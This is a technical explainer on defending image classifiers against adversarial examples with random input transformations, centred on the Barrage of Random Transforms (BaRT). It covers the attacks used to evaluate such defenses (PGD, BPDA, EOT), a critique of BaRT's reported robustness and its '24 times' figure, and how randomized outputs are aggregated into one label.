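# Barrages of random image transformations as a defense against adversarial examples, and how to evaluate them

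## Adversarial examples, random transformations and the attacks built for them

A random-transformation defense protects an image classifier against images deliberately altered to fool it. The defense randomly changes each image before it reaches the neural network, for instance by resizing it, blurring it or adding noise, so the attacker cannot know exactly what input the network will get. The best-known example is the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which chains many individually weak transformations. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues introduced it in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2019) and reported up to 24 times the accuracy under attack of previous work. This claim is hard to test, mostly because of how attacks find their perturbations.

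### Adversarial examples and how attacks find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a hardly perceptible change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reproduces the usual illustration, a photograph that a network labels a panda with 57.7% confidence before the change and a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after it. The two versions can look identical to a person, and researchers are still studying why such small changes fool networks, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

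The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much an attacker can change an image. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets an attacker raise or lower each value by at most eight steps. This budget limits the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single value. Some papers instead limit the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

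Within the budget, the attacker wants the change that does the most damage. Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, write the task as

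$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \underset{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ L(x+\delta,\, y),$$

where x is the original image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and L the loss.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), uses this once and moves every value by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

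$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right).$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, α for the step size and S for the set of allowed perturbations, while sgn keeps only the sign of each component. Π is the projection: any value that has strayed more than ε from its original goes back to the edge of the allowed range. (The name has "descent" in it because the method is gradient descent on the negative of the loss.)

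Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture assumes that the gradient is useful, which random-transformation defenses put in doubt.

### Measuring robustness

*RobustBench* (2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Checking every perturbation is computationally intractable in general, so evaluators run an attack and count the images that the network still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that stronger attacks cause more errors and so give a lower, tighter bound. A high measured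 accuracy may therefore result from a weak attack rather than a good defense. Clean accuracy, the share of images labeled correctly without an attack, does not depend on attack strength.

An evaluation also has to specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network, its weights and the defense. If the defense is random, the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the draws at test time. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defense. In its checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, and running adaptive attacks with end-to-end access to it.

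Adversarial training is the main rival to transforming the input. It trains the network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns, which Mądry and colleagues express as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the images it produces. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against PGD. However, the method lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and it slows training because each step needs a fresh attack. BaRT's developers, writing for NVIDIA, said it increases training time by orders of magnitude and thought it did not scale to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

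### Why transforming the image first seemed promising

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) noted in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that examples from the standard attacks often stopped working after minor transformations. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) turned this fragility into a defense, which was appealing because it needed no retraining. They reasoned that attacks with many steps overfit to the network they target, so resizing or padding the image might destroy the structure of the perturbation. If the transformation was random, even a white-box attacker could not know in advance which version of the image the network would receive.

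Xie and colleagues' defense resizes a 299×299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it with zeros, at a random position, to 331×331. This gives 12,528 possible patterns. The defense leaves the network unchanged and lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly. On 5,000 ImageNet images that every tested network had classified correctly, Inception-v3 with the defense still got 97.3% right. To simulate an attacker unaware of the defense, the researchers used the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method that searches for a small successful perturbation. Accuracy under this attack was 0% without the defense and 96.9% with it.

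They also tested the defense against an attacker who knew about the randomization. The strongest version of this attack optimized against 21 fixed patterns at once, and it reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 62.9% with the Carlini–Wagner attack and to 32.8% with the fast gradient sign method at a perturbation budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. They wrote that attacking all 12,528 patterns was "computationally impossible" and "may not even converge". *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) records that the defense, combined with an adversarially trained network, finished second of 107 in a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference.

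In a side experiment, Xie and colleagues cut the defense down to four padding positions, one pixel apart, optimized the attack against three of them and tested it on the fourth. Inception-v3 still classified 70.2% of images correctly under Carlini–Wagner and 97.2% under DeepFool, another iterative attack. Xie and colleagues took this as evidence that padding works, but it fits at least as well with the attacks being so brittle that a one-pixel shift ruins them. In that case, the result is weak evidence about whether sturdier perturbations exist.

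In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried five transformations on ImageNet. Three were simple: cropping and rescaling, reducing the colour depth to 3 bits, and JPEG compression. The fourth, total variance minimization, keeps a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the "simplest" image consistent with them. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from 5×5-pixel patches in a database of a million taken from clean images, so none of the attacker's pixels remain.

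The best defense from Guo and colleagues stopped 60% of gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. Their gray-box attacker has the network and its weights but doesn't know about the defense, so neither result covers white-box attacks. They still concluded that a strong transformation defense should be "non-differentiable and randomized". Non-differentiability would keep the attacker from computing a gradient, and randomization would force the attacker to find one perturbation that works for a distribution of transformed images, which is harder than fooling the network on a single image.

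### Missing gradients and random gradients

Both properties interfere with the attacker's gradient without necessarily removing adversarial examples. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defense's gradients fail to point towards adversarial examples that still exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) described gradient masking and a way around it, which is to train a substitute network, attack that network, and use the resulting examples against the defended one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defenses whose design causes masking and built attacks for the different ways it happens.

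Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong. For example, reducing the colour depth to 3 bits rounds each value to the nearest of eight levels, spaced 1/7 apart. Values of 0.36, 0.37 and 0.38 all round to 3/7, so the slope at 0.37 is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet a budget of 8/255 allows an attack to lower 0.37 to 0.34, which rounds to 2/7. This changes the network's input by about 0.14, more than four times the budget, so the defense can still be vulnerable where the gradient is zero.

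The remedy is backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the network's output, and a backward pass, which works back from the output to the input. BPDA uses the real transformation g on the forward pass and substitutes a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass only. If the transformation leaves the image looking much the same, so that g(x) ≈ x, the stand-in can be the identity function, which changes nothing:

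$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

In the rounding example, the attacker rounds the image, computes the gradient at the rounded image, and applies it to the unrounded one. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. If a transformation changes the image a lot, the attacker needs a closer stand-in, such as a small neural network trained to imitate it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that the attacker still has to use the real transformation in the forward pass, because using the stand-in in both passes made the attack many times less effective or caused it to fail.

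Random gradients are a separate problem. An attacker can compute a gradient, but each one applies to only one random draw of the defense. A step that raises the loss for an image padded on the left may lower it for the same image padded on the right. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging gradients over many draws. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues originally invented it for physical objects, which must fool a classifier from many angles. They 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. In a test closer to this report's subject, they altered 1,000 ImageNet images and put each through 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, translation, brightness change and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen label 96.4% of the time.

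An EOT attack maximizes the average of some quantity f, such as the loss, over the distribution T of transformations. It rests on an identity and a sample average:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

The equality holds because the distribution of transformations does not depend on the image. With a finite set of patterns, the expectation is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the weighted sum of the individual gradients. The approximation on the right makes the attack practical. At every step, the attacker draws k fresh transformations, computes a gradient through each, averages the gradients, and takes a PGD step along the sign of the average. If a transformation is non-differentiable as well as random, the attacker uses BPDA to get the gradient for each draw.

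The error of a gradient average over k random draws shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. It depends on how much the gradients vary between draws, not on how many draws are possible, so the average can be estimated without listing all the patterns.

### How the two defenses fell

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied these methods to nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, including those of Xie et al. and Guo et al. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

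They concluded that the earlier 21-pattern attack on random resizing and padding had overfitted to its fixed patterns. EOT, with fresh draws at each step, reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031. Every attack also produced the wrong label they had chosen in advance. This held even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten random draws. The 32.8% figure came from a larger budget of 10/255, or about 0.039, so a looser limit cannot explain the difference.

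The transformations of Guo and colleagues needed a different tool in each case. EOT alone beat cropping and rescaling. BPDA with the identity function beat colour-depth reduction and JPEG compression. Total variance minimization and quilting, the two that were supposed to be strong because they were both random and non-differentiable, took EOT and BPDA together. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defense at the smallest perturbation that Guo and colleagues had considered, an ℓ2 change equal to 1% of the image's own norm. (The 2018 paper gives the same perturbation as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in its text and 0.005 in its table. Only the smaller figure is possible, because no pixel value exceeds 1.)

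This zero is not quite comparable with the 60% and 90% that Guo and colleagues reported, because those figures assumed an attacker who did not know about the defense. But they had also argued that randomness and non-differentiability would make the defense hard to attack even for someone who did know about it, and that proved wrong. Adversarial training held up far better: the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about what its developers had claimed.

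### Whether weak defenses add up

If each transformation can be defeated on its own, the natural response is to combine several. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combined defenses against attackers who adapted to them. The first, feature squeezing, compares the network's output on the original image with its outputs after colour-depth reduction and after smoothing, and flags the image if they differ too much. The second, "specialists+1", combines one general classifier with many that each handle a subset of the classes. The third runs three independently published detectors of adversarial examples side by side.

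The measure was distortion, the ℓ2 size of the change an attacker needs. A good combination should force it up a long way.

| Combination tested by He and colleagues | Images | No defense | Combined defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

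The distortion rose, but He and colleagues still judged the changes small, and imperceptible on CIFAR-10. The combination also added little to its best component, colour-depth reduction, which alone required a distortion of 3.86 on the digits and 0.945 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the combined scheme's.

Their explanation was that adversarial examples carry over from one defense to another. The evidence for this is mixed. Examples built against either of two detectors fooled the third more than 90% of the time, but examples built against the third fooled the other two only about a fifth of the time. Transfer may explain some of the weakness, but it doesn't obviously explain all of it. The tests were also small, using 100 images from each collection, and none of the combinations used randomness when classifying an image.

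That left open whether a much larger, randomized combination would work. Raff and colleagues set out to overturn what they called the "common understanding" that combining simple transformations is not enough. According to the account on NVIDIA's site, earlier work had broken combinations of up to three transformations, and BaRT would use 25. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues had observed that a wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, so a wide enough one might require a perturbation larger than the attacker is allowed.

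The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which presents BaRT as a "reply" to EOT, stresses the number of combinations instead. Choosing k of n transformations in random order gives n!/(n−k)! sequences, before counting the random settings of each transformation. This is the weaker argument, because EOT only samples transformations and doesn't need to enumerate them, and 12,528 patterns had not stopped it. A bigger barrage could still defeat EOT if its gradients varied so much from draw to draw that the average over as many samples as an attacker could compute was mostly noise.

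## How the Barrage of Random Transforms works and how its authors tested it

Before a neural network classifies an image, BaRT picks k transformations at random from a pool of 25 and applies them in a random order, each with random settings. (From here on, k is the number of transformations, not the number of draws that an EOT attack averages over.) The earlier defense of random resizing and padding varied only the picture's size and position. BaRT also changes the picture's colours, contrast, fine detail and shape, so its gradients ought to vary more from draw to draw.

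### The 25 transformations

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists ten groups of transformations. The examples below mostly follow the descriptions Sitawarin and colleagues gave when they rebuilt the defense.

| Group | Transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Colour precision reduction | 1 | Cut the number of colour levels to a random value |
| JPEG noise | 1 | Compress the image as a JPEG of random quality |
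| Swirl | 1 | Twist the pixels around a point, with random radius and strength |
| Noise injection | 1 | Add Gaussian noise to every pixel |
| FFT perturbation | 1 | Split the image into waves of different frequencies and delete some at random |
| Zoom | 2 | Crop a random part and enlarge it to the original size |
| Colour space | 4 | Convert to hue, saturation and value, add noise, and convert back |
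| Contrast | 3 | Spread the brightness levels more evenly (histogram equalization) |
| Greyscale | 4 | Mix the red, green and blue channels in random proportions |
| Denoising | 7 | Replace each pixel with the median of its neighbours |

The group sizes come from comparing two later lists. Liu, DiValentin and colleagues, in *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks*, list 33 transformations, including all of BaRT's. Removing random padding, the Wiener filter and a second JPEG entry leaves 30, which is also the number Sitawarin and colleagues give for BaRT when they count each kind of noise separately. Counting the six kinds of noise as one transformation brings the total back to 25.

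### How BaRT draws a sequence

If k is 3, BaRT might add JPEG noise to a photograph, shift its hue and then swirl it. The next time it receives the same photograph, it might blur it, turn it partly grey and zoom in. The order can also matter, because reducing the number of colours and then blurring produces in-between shades, while blurring first and then reducing the colours leaves flat bands.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* writes the whole chain as

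$$f\Big(t_{\pi(1)}\big(t_{\pi(2)}(\dots t_{\pi(k)}(A(x))\dots)\big)\Big),$$

where f is the network, each t is a transformation with its own random settings, π is the random order and A(x) is the image after the attacker has changed it. The innermost transformation acts first. A(x) sits inside everything else because the attacker has to commit to a perturbation before BaRT draws anything.

How many sequences are possible depends on whether BaRT can draw two transformations from the same group, and accounts of the defense differ on this. The textbook's formula, n!/(n−k)!, has no such limit. For k = 10 it gives 25!/15!, or about 11.9 trillion sequences. But when Liu and colleagues set out to test BaRT's approach, they drew five transformations from five different groups. NVIDIA also gives a maximum of ten transformations per image, which matches the number of groups. If BaRT takes at most one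 transformation from each group, the count for k = 10 is

$$10! \times (1^5 \times 2 \times 4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 7) = 3{,}628{,}800 \times 672 \approx 2.4\ \text{billion}.$$

The paper seems more likely to mean one transform per group, which makes the count nearly 5,000 times smaller. This would also make BaRT more predictable at k = 10 than it sounds, because every image would go through a swirl, a JPEG compression and a colour reduction, and the attacker would know this. Only the order of the transforms, their settings and the choices within the five larger groups would remain uncertain.

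Many of the sequences in either count may produce similar images. Liu and colleagues found that the order of strong and weak transformations in a combination made very little difference to how well it detected adversarial examples. Their test was easier to pass than the one BaRT faces, because they made the examples by attacking an undefended network. Still, their result suggests that counting every ordering as a separate obstacle overstates how hard the defense is to attack.

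### Training and prediction

BaRT distorts images so much that its network has to be trained on transformed images, whereas Xie and colleagues could put random resizing and padding in front of an existing network. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), who contacted BaRT's developers in order to rebuild it, describe the training procedure in *Beware the Black-Box*. Raff and colleagues started with a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, already trained on ImageNet, and trained it for another 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, on transformed images. For each image, they drew a number T between 0 and 5 and transformed the image T times.

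This takes much less computation than adversarial training. A CPU can transform the images, so *Trustworthy Machine Learning* compares the overhead to that of ordinary data augmentation, such as flipping or cropping training images. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs eleven forward and backward passes for every one in ordinary training.

Retraining doesn't recover all of the lost accuracy. On clean ImageNet images, ResNet50 got 76% right without BaRT and 65% with it. The loss was larger when Mahmood and colleagues tested the defense on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Their undefended network reached 92.78%. With the original training recipe, BaRT reached 98.87% on the training images but only 62.65% on new ones, which means the network had largely memorized its training set. Training from scratch on transformed images raised accuracy on new images to 70.53%.

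Accounts also differ on how BaRT chooses its final label. NVIDIA describes randomly selecting transformations once for each image and then classifying the result. Sitawarin and colleagues describe classifying the image after each of several independent draws and taking the most frequent label. An attacker could fool the network on a single draw by chance, but would have to fool it on most draws to change the outcome of a vote.

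### The case for a barrage

BaRT's developers thought it would be hard to find a single perturbation that keeps working under all the possible combinations of transformations. This argument does not require any single transformation to be strong. The developers tested each one separately and, according to NVIDIA, could defeat any of them with 100% reliability.

Suppose an attacker adds a faint, fine-grained pattern to a photograph of a dog. Blurring removes fine patterns, so the attacker has to make the pattern coarser. Swirls and zooms move it, so it can't depend on its exact position. Colour-space and greyscale changes stop it from relying on a particular colour contrast. Each new requirement rules out some perturbations that met the earlier ones, while the perturbation budget stays the same. That budget doesn't limit the dog's shape, which is large and distinct, and the network has trained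 on many distorted images of dogs.

In the best case for the defender, no perturbation within the budget meets all these requirements, so BaRT would be robust even against a perfect attack. But NVIDIA argues that the defense could be useful even if such perturbations exist, because finding them would take too much computation.

The defender applies several transformations to an image, which takes a few hundred milliseconds, and runs the network on the result. An attacker who uses EOT with 40 draws has to do this 40 times at every step, with a backward pass each time. An attack of 40 steps, for example, would need 1,600 transformed images. At 0.3 seconds each, the transformations alone would take eight minutes for one photograph if the attacker ran them one after another. NVIDIA reports that running all the attacks against BaRT took almost a year of computing on a DGX, its multi-GPU server.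 The company compares this with cryptography, where a system doesn't have to be unbreakable in principle as long as breaking it would take too much computation to attempt.

The comparison with encryption keys is limited because adding a transformation to BaRT slows down both the attacker and the defender. Adding one bit to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, but adds almost no work for the defender. With BaRT, an attacker who keeps the same number of steps and draws still does roughly the same multiple of the defender's work. That multiple grows only if longer sequences require more steps or draws, which they may well do because noisier gradients take more draws to average out.

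The year of computing is also a poor estimate of the computing needed to make one adversarial example. It covered the whole evaluation, with different attacks and numbers of transformations, while a real attacker may need to fool the network on only a single image. Most of the attacks on BaRT in that evaluation also left a good share of images correctly classified, so the computing they used doesn't show how much a better attack would need.

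### The original attacks

According to Mahmood and colleagues, the original tests used the fast gradient sign method, PGD, and an attack that combined EOT with BPDA. For EOT, Raff and colleagues averaged over 10 or 40 draws. NVIDIA called 40 "unheard of" and said it ran hundreds of jobs, each on four high-end GPUs. Raff and colleagues also raised the perturbation budget to as much as 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, which they said nobody had tested before. At that budget, an attacker can shift every colour value by up to about an eighth of its full range.

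This evaluation was serious by the standards of 2019. Sitawarin and colleagues, who later criticized it, describe PGD with EOT as the state of the art at the time.

The BPDA part was more elaborate than substituting the identity function. Some of BaRT's transformations, such as JPEG compression and colour reduction, have no useful gradient, so Raff and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate transformations. In the notation of Sitawarin and colleagues, who trained their own copies with the same architecture, the stand-in t̃ for a transformation t has to minimize

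$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\big\|\tilde t_\phi(x_i;\theta) - t(x_i;\theta)\big\|_2,$$

where the x's are N training images, φ is the set of weights of the stand-in and θ is the random settings of the transformation. In words, the stand-in should turn each image into something as close as possible to what the real transformation would produce with the same settings.

The stand-in therefore needs those settings as input, along with the image. Its input has three colour channels, two channels for each pixel's coordinates, and one channel for each setting, with the same value at every pixel. The coordinates help with transformations such as the swirl, whose effect depends on where a pixel is. Six convolutional layers process this input. The first five combine values from 5×5-pixel neighbourhoods and the last from 3×3 ones. The original input also feeds directly into every layer except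 the last.

The strength of such an attack depends on how accurate its stand-ins are. At k = 10, the gradient may have to pass through as many as ten of them in a row, each with its own error. Sitawarin and colleagues later found that the stand-ins approximate the real gradients poorly.

### The original results

NVIDIA's article gives the main results on ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's top prediction is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its top five predictions.

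| Model | Top-1, clean (%) | Top-1, attacked (%) | Top-5, clean (%) | Top-5, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 78 | 0.7 | 94 | 4.4 |
| Inception v3 with adversarial training | 78 | 1.5 | 94 | 5.5 |
| ResNet50 | 76 | 0.0 | 93 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50 with BaRT, k = 5 | 65 | 16 | 85 | 51 |
| ResNet50 with BaRT, k = 10 | 65 | 36 | 85 | 57 |

The last three rows give the cleanest comparison because they all use ResNet50. Without BaRT, the attack fooled the network on nearly every image. With ten transformations, the network classified 36% of the attacked images correctly, a little over half of the 65% it classified correctly without an attack.

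Increasing the number of transformations, k, from five to ten more than doubled top-1 accuracy under attack but raised top-5 accuracy only from 51% to 57%. So at k = 5, the attack often pushed the correct label out of first place but left it in the top five. Many of those images may have been close to the network's decision boundary, where small differences in the attack or the random transformations could change the outcome.

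The authors' theory predicts the improvement with k, since a longer barrage should leave fewer perturbations that work. But these results can't distinguish that explanation from a failing attack. More transformations mean noisier gradients and more imperfect stand-ins, so the same attack with the same number of draws would do worse at k = 10 even if just as many adversarial examples existed.

The clean accuracy is 65% for both k = 5 and k = 10, which is odd because the second setting applies twice as many distortions and the training described by Mahmood and colleagues used no more than five. Perhaps both rows repeat one measurement. If so, the true clean accuracy at k = 10 may be lower than 65%. The table also omits the perturbation budget and the number of PGD steps, so readers cannot compare the 36% with results from other evaluations.

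Raff and colleagues also tested two targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label, such as a speed-limit sign instead of a stop sign. Both succeeded less often as the number of transformations (k) rose, and at k = 10 the success rate was 0%. NVIDIA concluded that an attacker "can't fool this defense into making arbitrary errors".

That conclusion is too strong. Forcing a wrong label chosen in advance is harder than causing any error, especially with 1,000 classes, so a weak attack will fall to 0% success on the targeted task first. Random resizing and padding had also looked difficult to attack until Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made the classifier output their chosen label every time. A success rate of 0% shows only that these two attacks failed, and the same doubts about their gradients apply.

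The claim that BaRT held up at large budgets has the same weakness. In the results reproduced in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, accuracy did not drop much as the budget increased and never reached zero, even at budgets near 32. The textbook presented this as a sign of strength and still ranked BaRT among the state-of-the-art defenses in 2023.

### Where "24 times" comes from

The figure of 24 comes from dividing two accuracies in the table, 36% for BaRT with k = 10 and 1.5% for the adversarially trained Inception v3. In NVIDIA's text, it appears alongside the top-5 accuracy of 57.1%, but the top-5 ratio is only about 10. The table's caption links the figure to top-1 accuracy.

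This ratio depends heavily on the baseline's low score. The improvement would have been 12 times if the baseline had scored 3% instead of 1.5%. It would have been 51 times measured against the undefended Inception v3, and it has no finite value against the undefended ResNet50. The gain of 34.5 percentage points is a more stable way to describe the same result.

The two models also have different architectures, though this probably matters little. Without a defense, both networks' accuracy falls to nearly zero under attack, and their clean accuracies are only two points apart. Testing an adversarially trained ResNet50 would have shown whether the architecture affected the comparison.

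The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of Inception v3 under attack only from 0.7% to 1.5%, so the trained model had hardly any protection. It also lost no clean accuracy, although adversarial training usually lowers it. A weak attack during training would explain both results. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step, does not work well for adversarial training. Whatever the reason, beating this model is little evidence of how BaRT compares with adversarial training done well, such as the network of Mądry and colleagues that kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That network had an easier task with only ten classes, so its score doesn't show that adversarial training would have beaten BaRT on ImageNet.

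Even with a better baseline, the two measurements would not be equally reliable. PGD can use the exact gradient of an ordinary Inception v3, but against BaRT it had to use an average of noisy gradients that had passed through imperfect stand-ins. Both accuracies are upper bounds, but the first can be at most 1.5 points too high, while the second could be 36 points too high. The ratio of two upper bounds is not itself a bound, so the true improvement could be larger than 24 times, much smaller, or nonexistent. A large error is a realistic possibility, since Sitawarin and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of a tuned defense of the same kind from 89% to 6% on Imagenette.

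## Defining the defense under test and what counts as breaking it

The defense whose accuracy fell from 89% to 6% was a reconstruction of BaRT by Sitawarin and colleagues. Raff and colleagues helped with implementation details but could not release their code or trained network. Sitawarin and colleagues left out seam carving because of a patent, wavelet denoising because the existing implementation was incomplete, and non-local means denoising because it was too slow. They also had to decide how many times to transform each image, how to combine the results into one label, and how often that label had to be wrong before the attack counted as a success. Each of these choices can change the measured robustness, sometimes by more than a better attack would.

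### A formal model of the defense

Sitawarin and colleagues define the defense's output as an average over every way the random transformations could turn out:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta)}\big[\sigma\big(f(t(x;\theta))\big)\big] \;\approx\; g_n(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(f(t(x;\theta_i))\big).$$

Here θ is one random draw, t(x; θ) is the image after that draw's transformations, and f is the network, which outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function σ turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Nobody can compute the exact average g, so the defense averages the probabilities over n independent draws and predicts the class with the highest average. The default is n = 20.

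Each draw is a sequence of S transformations, where S is the number that BaRT's developers called k:

$$t(x;\theta) = t_{\theta^{(S)}}\circ\cdots\circ t_{\theta^{(1)}}(x), \qquad \theta^{(s)} = \big(\tau^{(s)},\ \beta^{(s)},\ \alpha^{(s)}\big).$$

The type τ is the kind of transformation at position s. The defense picks types uniformly at random from a pool of K, without repeats. The on/off variable β determines whether the transformation is applied, and each type has its own probability p of being on. The strength α, such as a rotation angle or a JPEG quality, comes from a uniform or normal distribution chosen in advance for that type. With S = 3, for example, a draw might consist of JPEG compression at quality 40, a vertical flip that is switched off, and a mild blur, so the network would receive an image that is compressed and blurred but not flipped.

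BaRT corresponds only roughly to leaving every transformation on, because the model has no rule about groups and can put two kinds of blur in the same sequence. BaRT probably took at most one transformation from each group, in which case the rebuilt version draws from a somewhat different distribution than the original.

### Turning many outputs into one label

A decision rule turns the n outputs into one prediction. The simplest is a majority vote, and the alternatives are to average the softmax probabilities, as in the formula above, or to average the logits. These rules can disagree about the same outputs. Suppose a network has to choose between "dog" and "cat" for two photographs of dogs, and the defense makes three draws for each:

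| | Probability of "dog" on the three draws | Majority vote | Mean softmax | Mean logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.45, 0.45, 0.95 | cat | dog (0.62) | dog |
| Second photograph | 0.90, 0.90, 0.0001 | dog | dog (0.60) | cat |

Voting misclassifies the first photograph because it doesn't account for confidence, so two near-ties outweigh one clear answer. Averaging logits misclassifies the second because logits are unbounded, so one extreme output can outweigh two confident ones. Softmax probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a single draw can move their average by at most 1/n.

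Sitawarin and colleagues compared all three rules on their tuned defense. Majority voting had poor accuracy on clean images and averaging logits had poor robustness, so they chose mean softmax as the best compromise. Going by the two photographs, voting suffers because heavy distortion probably produces many near-ties on clean images, while averaging logits lets an attacker succeed by making the network extremely wrong on a few draws.

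In *Anti-Adversarial Input with Self-Ensemble Model Transformations*, Rounds, Henry and Duskin preferred averaging logits to hard voting, because the results of hard voting oscillated depending on whether the number of votes was odd or even. With a random crop and zoom, going from 1 draw to 25 raised accuracy on adversarial images from 65.5% to 67.8% for one network and from 67.9% to 71.5% for another. But they made those images by attacking the undefended networks. Those attacks weren't designed to exploit the averaging, so this result doesn't contradict the weakness that Sitawarin and colleagues found.

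A decision rule can also be a trained model. Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, noticed that when voting over random transformations misclassified a clean image, the distribution of softmax outputs often still contained information about the right class. For each image they collected the outputs of 50 or 100 draws, estimated the distribution of each class's probability, and gave those distributions to a second, small classifier trained only on clean images. Compared with majority voting, this classifier raised accuracy on the MNIST digits by an average of 1.7 percentage points for clean images and 5.9 for adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10 the gains were 6.4 and 3.6 points.

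These gains were also measured using attacks on the undefended network. Kou and colleagues ran only one attack against the whole system, a black-box attack that sees only the final label. They left white-box attacks for future work, noting that EOT would be slow with so many draws and that one version of their second classifier, a random forest, has no gradient. These obstacles make the defense harder to test but are not evidence that it is robust. An evaluator has to treat the decision rule as part of the defense and attack the whole system.

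### How many draws a stable label needs

The exact average g(x) always gives the same label for the same image, even though each draw is random. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu argue in *Stochastic Security* (2020) that an evaluation should target this underlying classifier. Their defense "purifies" an image by making 1,500 small random changes that move it towards what a generative model scores as a natural picture. It then classifies the result, averaging the logits over repeated draws. Many images that got different labels on different tries with about 10 draws were consistently classified correctly with about 150.

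A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct class's margin over its closest rival varies from draw to draw, with a mean equal to a quarter of its standard deviation. The standard error of an average shrinks as 1/√n, so with 10 draws the mean margin is only 0.8 standard errors above zero, and the label is wrong about 21% of the time. With 150 draws it is 3.1 standard errors above zero, and the label is wrong about once in 900 tries. If the mean margin were a tenth of the standard deviation, even 150 draws would give the wrong label about 11% of the time. Because 150 draws may not be enough for every defense, an evaluator has to measure how many a particular defense needs.

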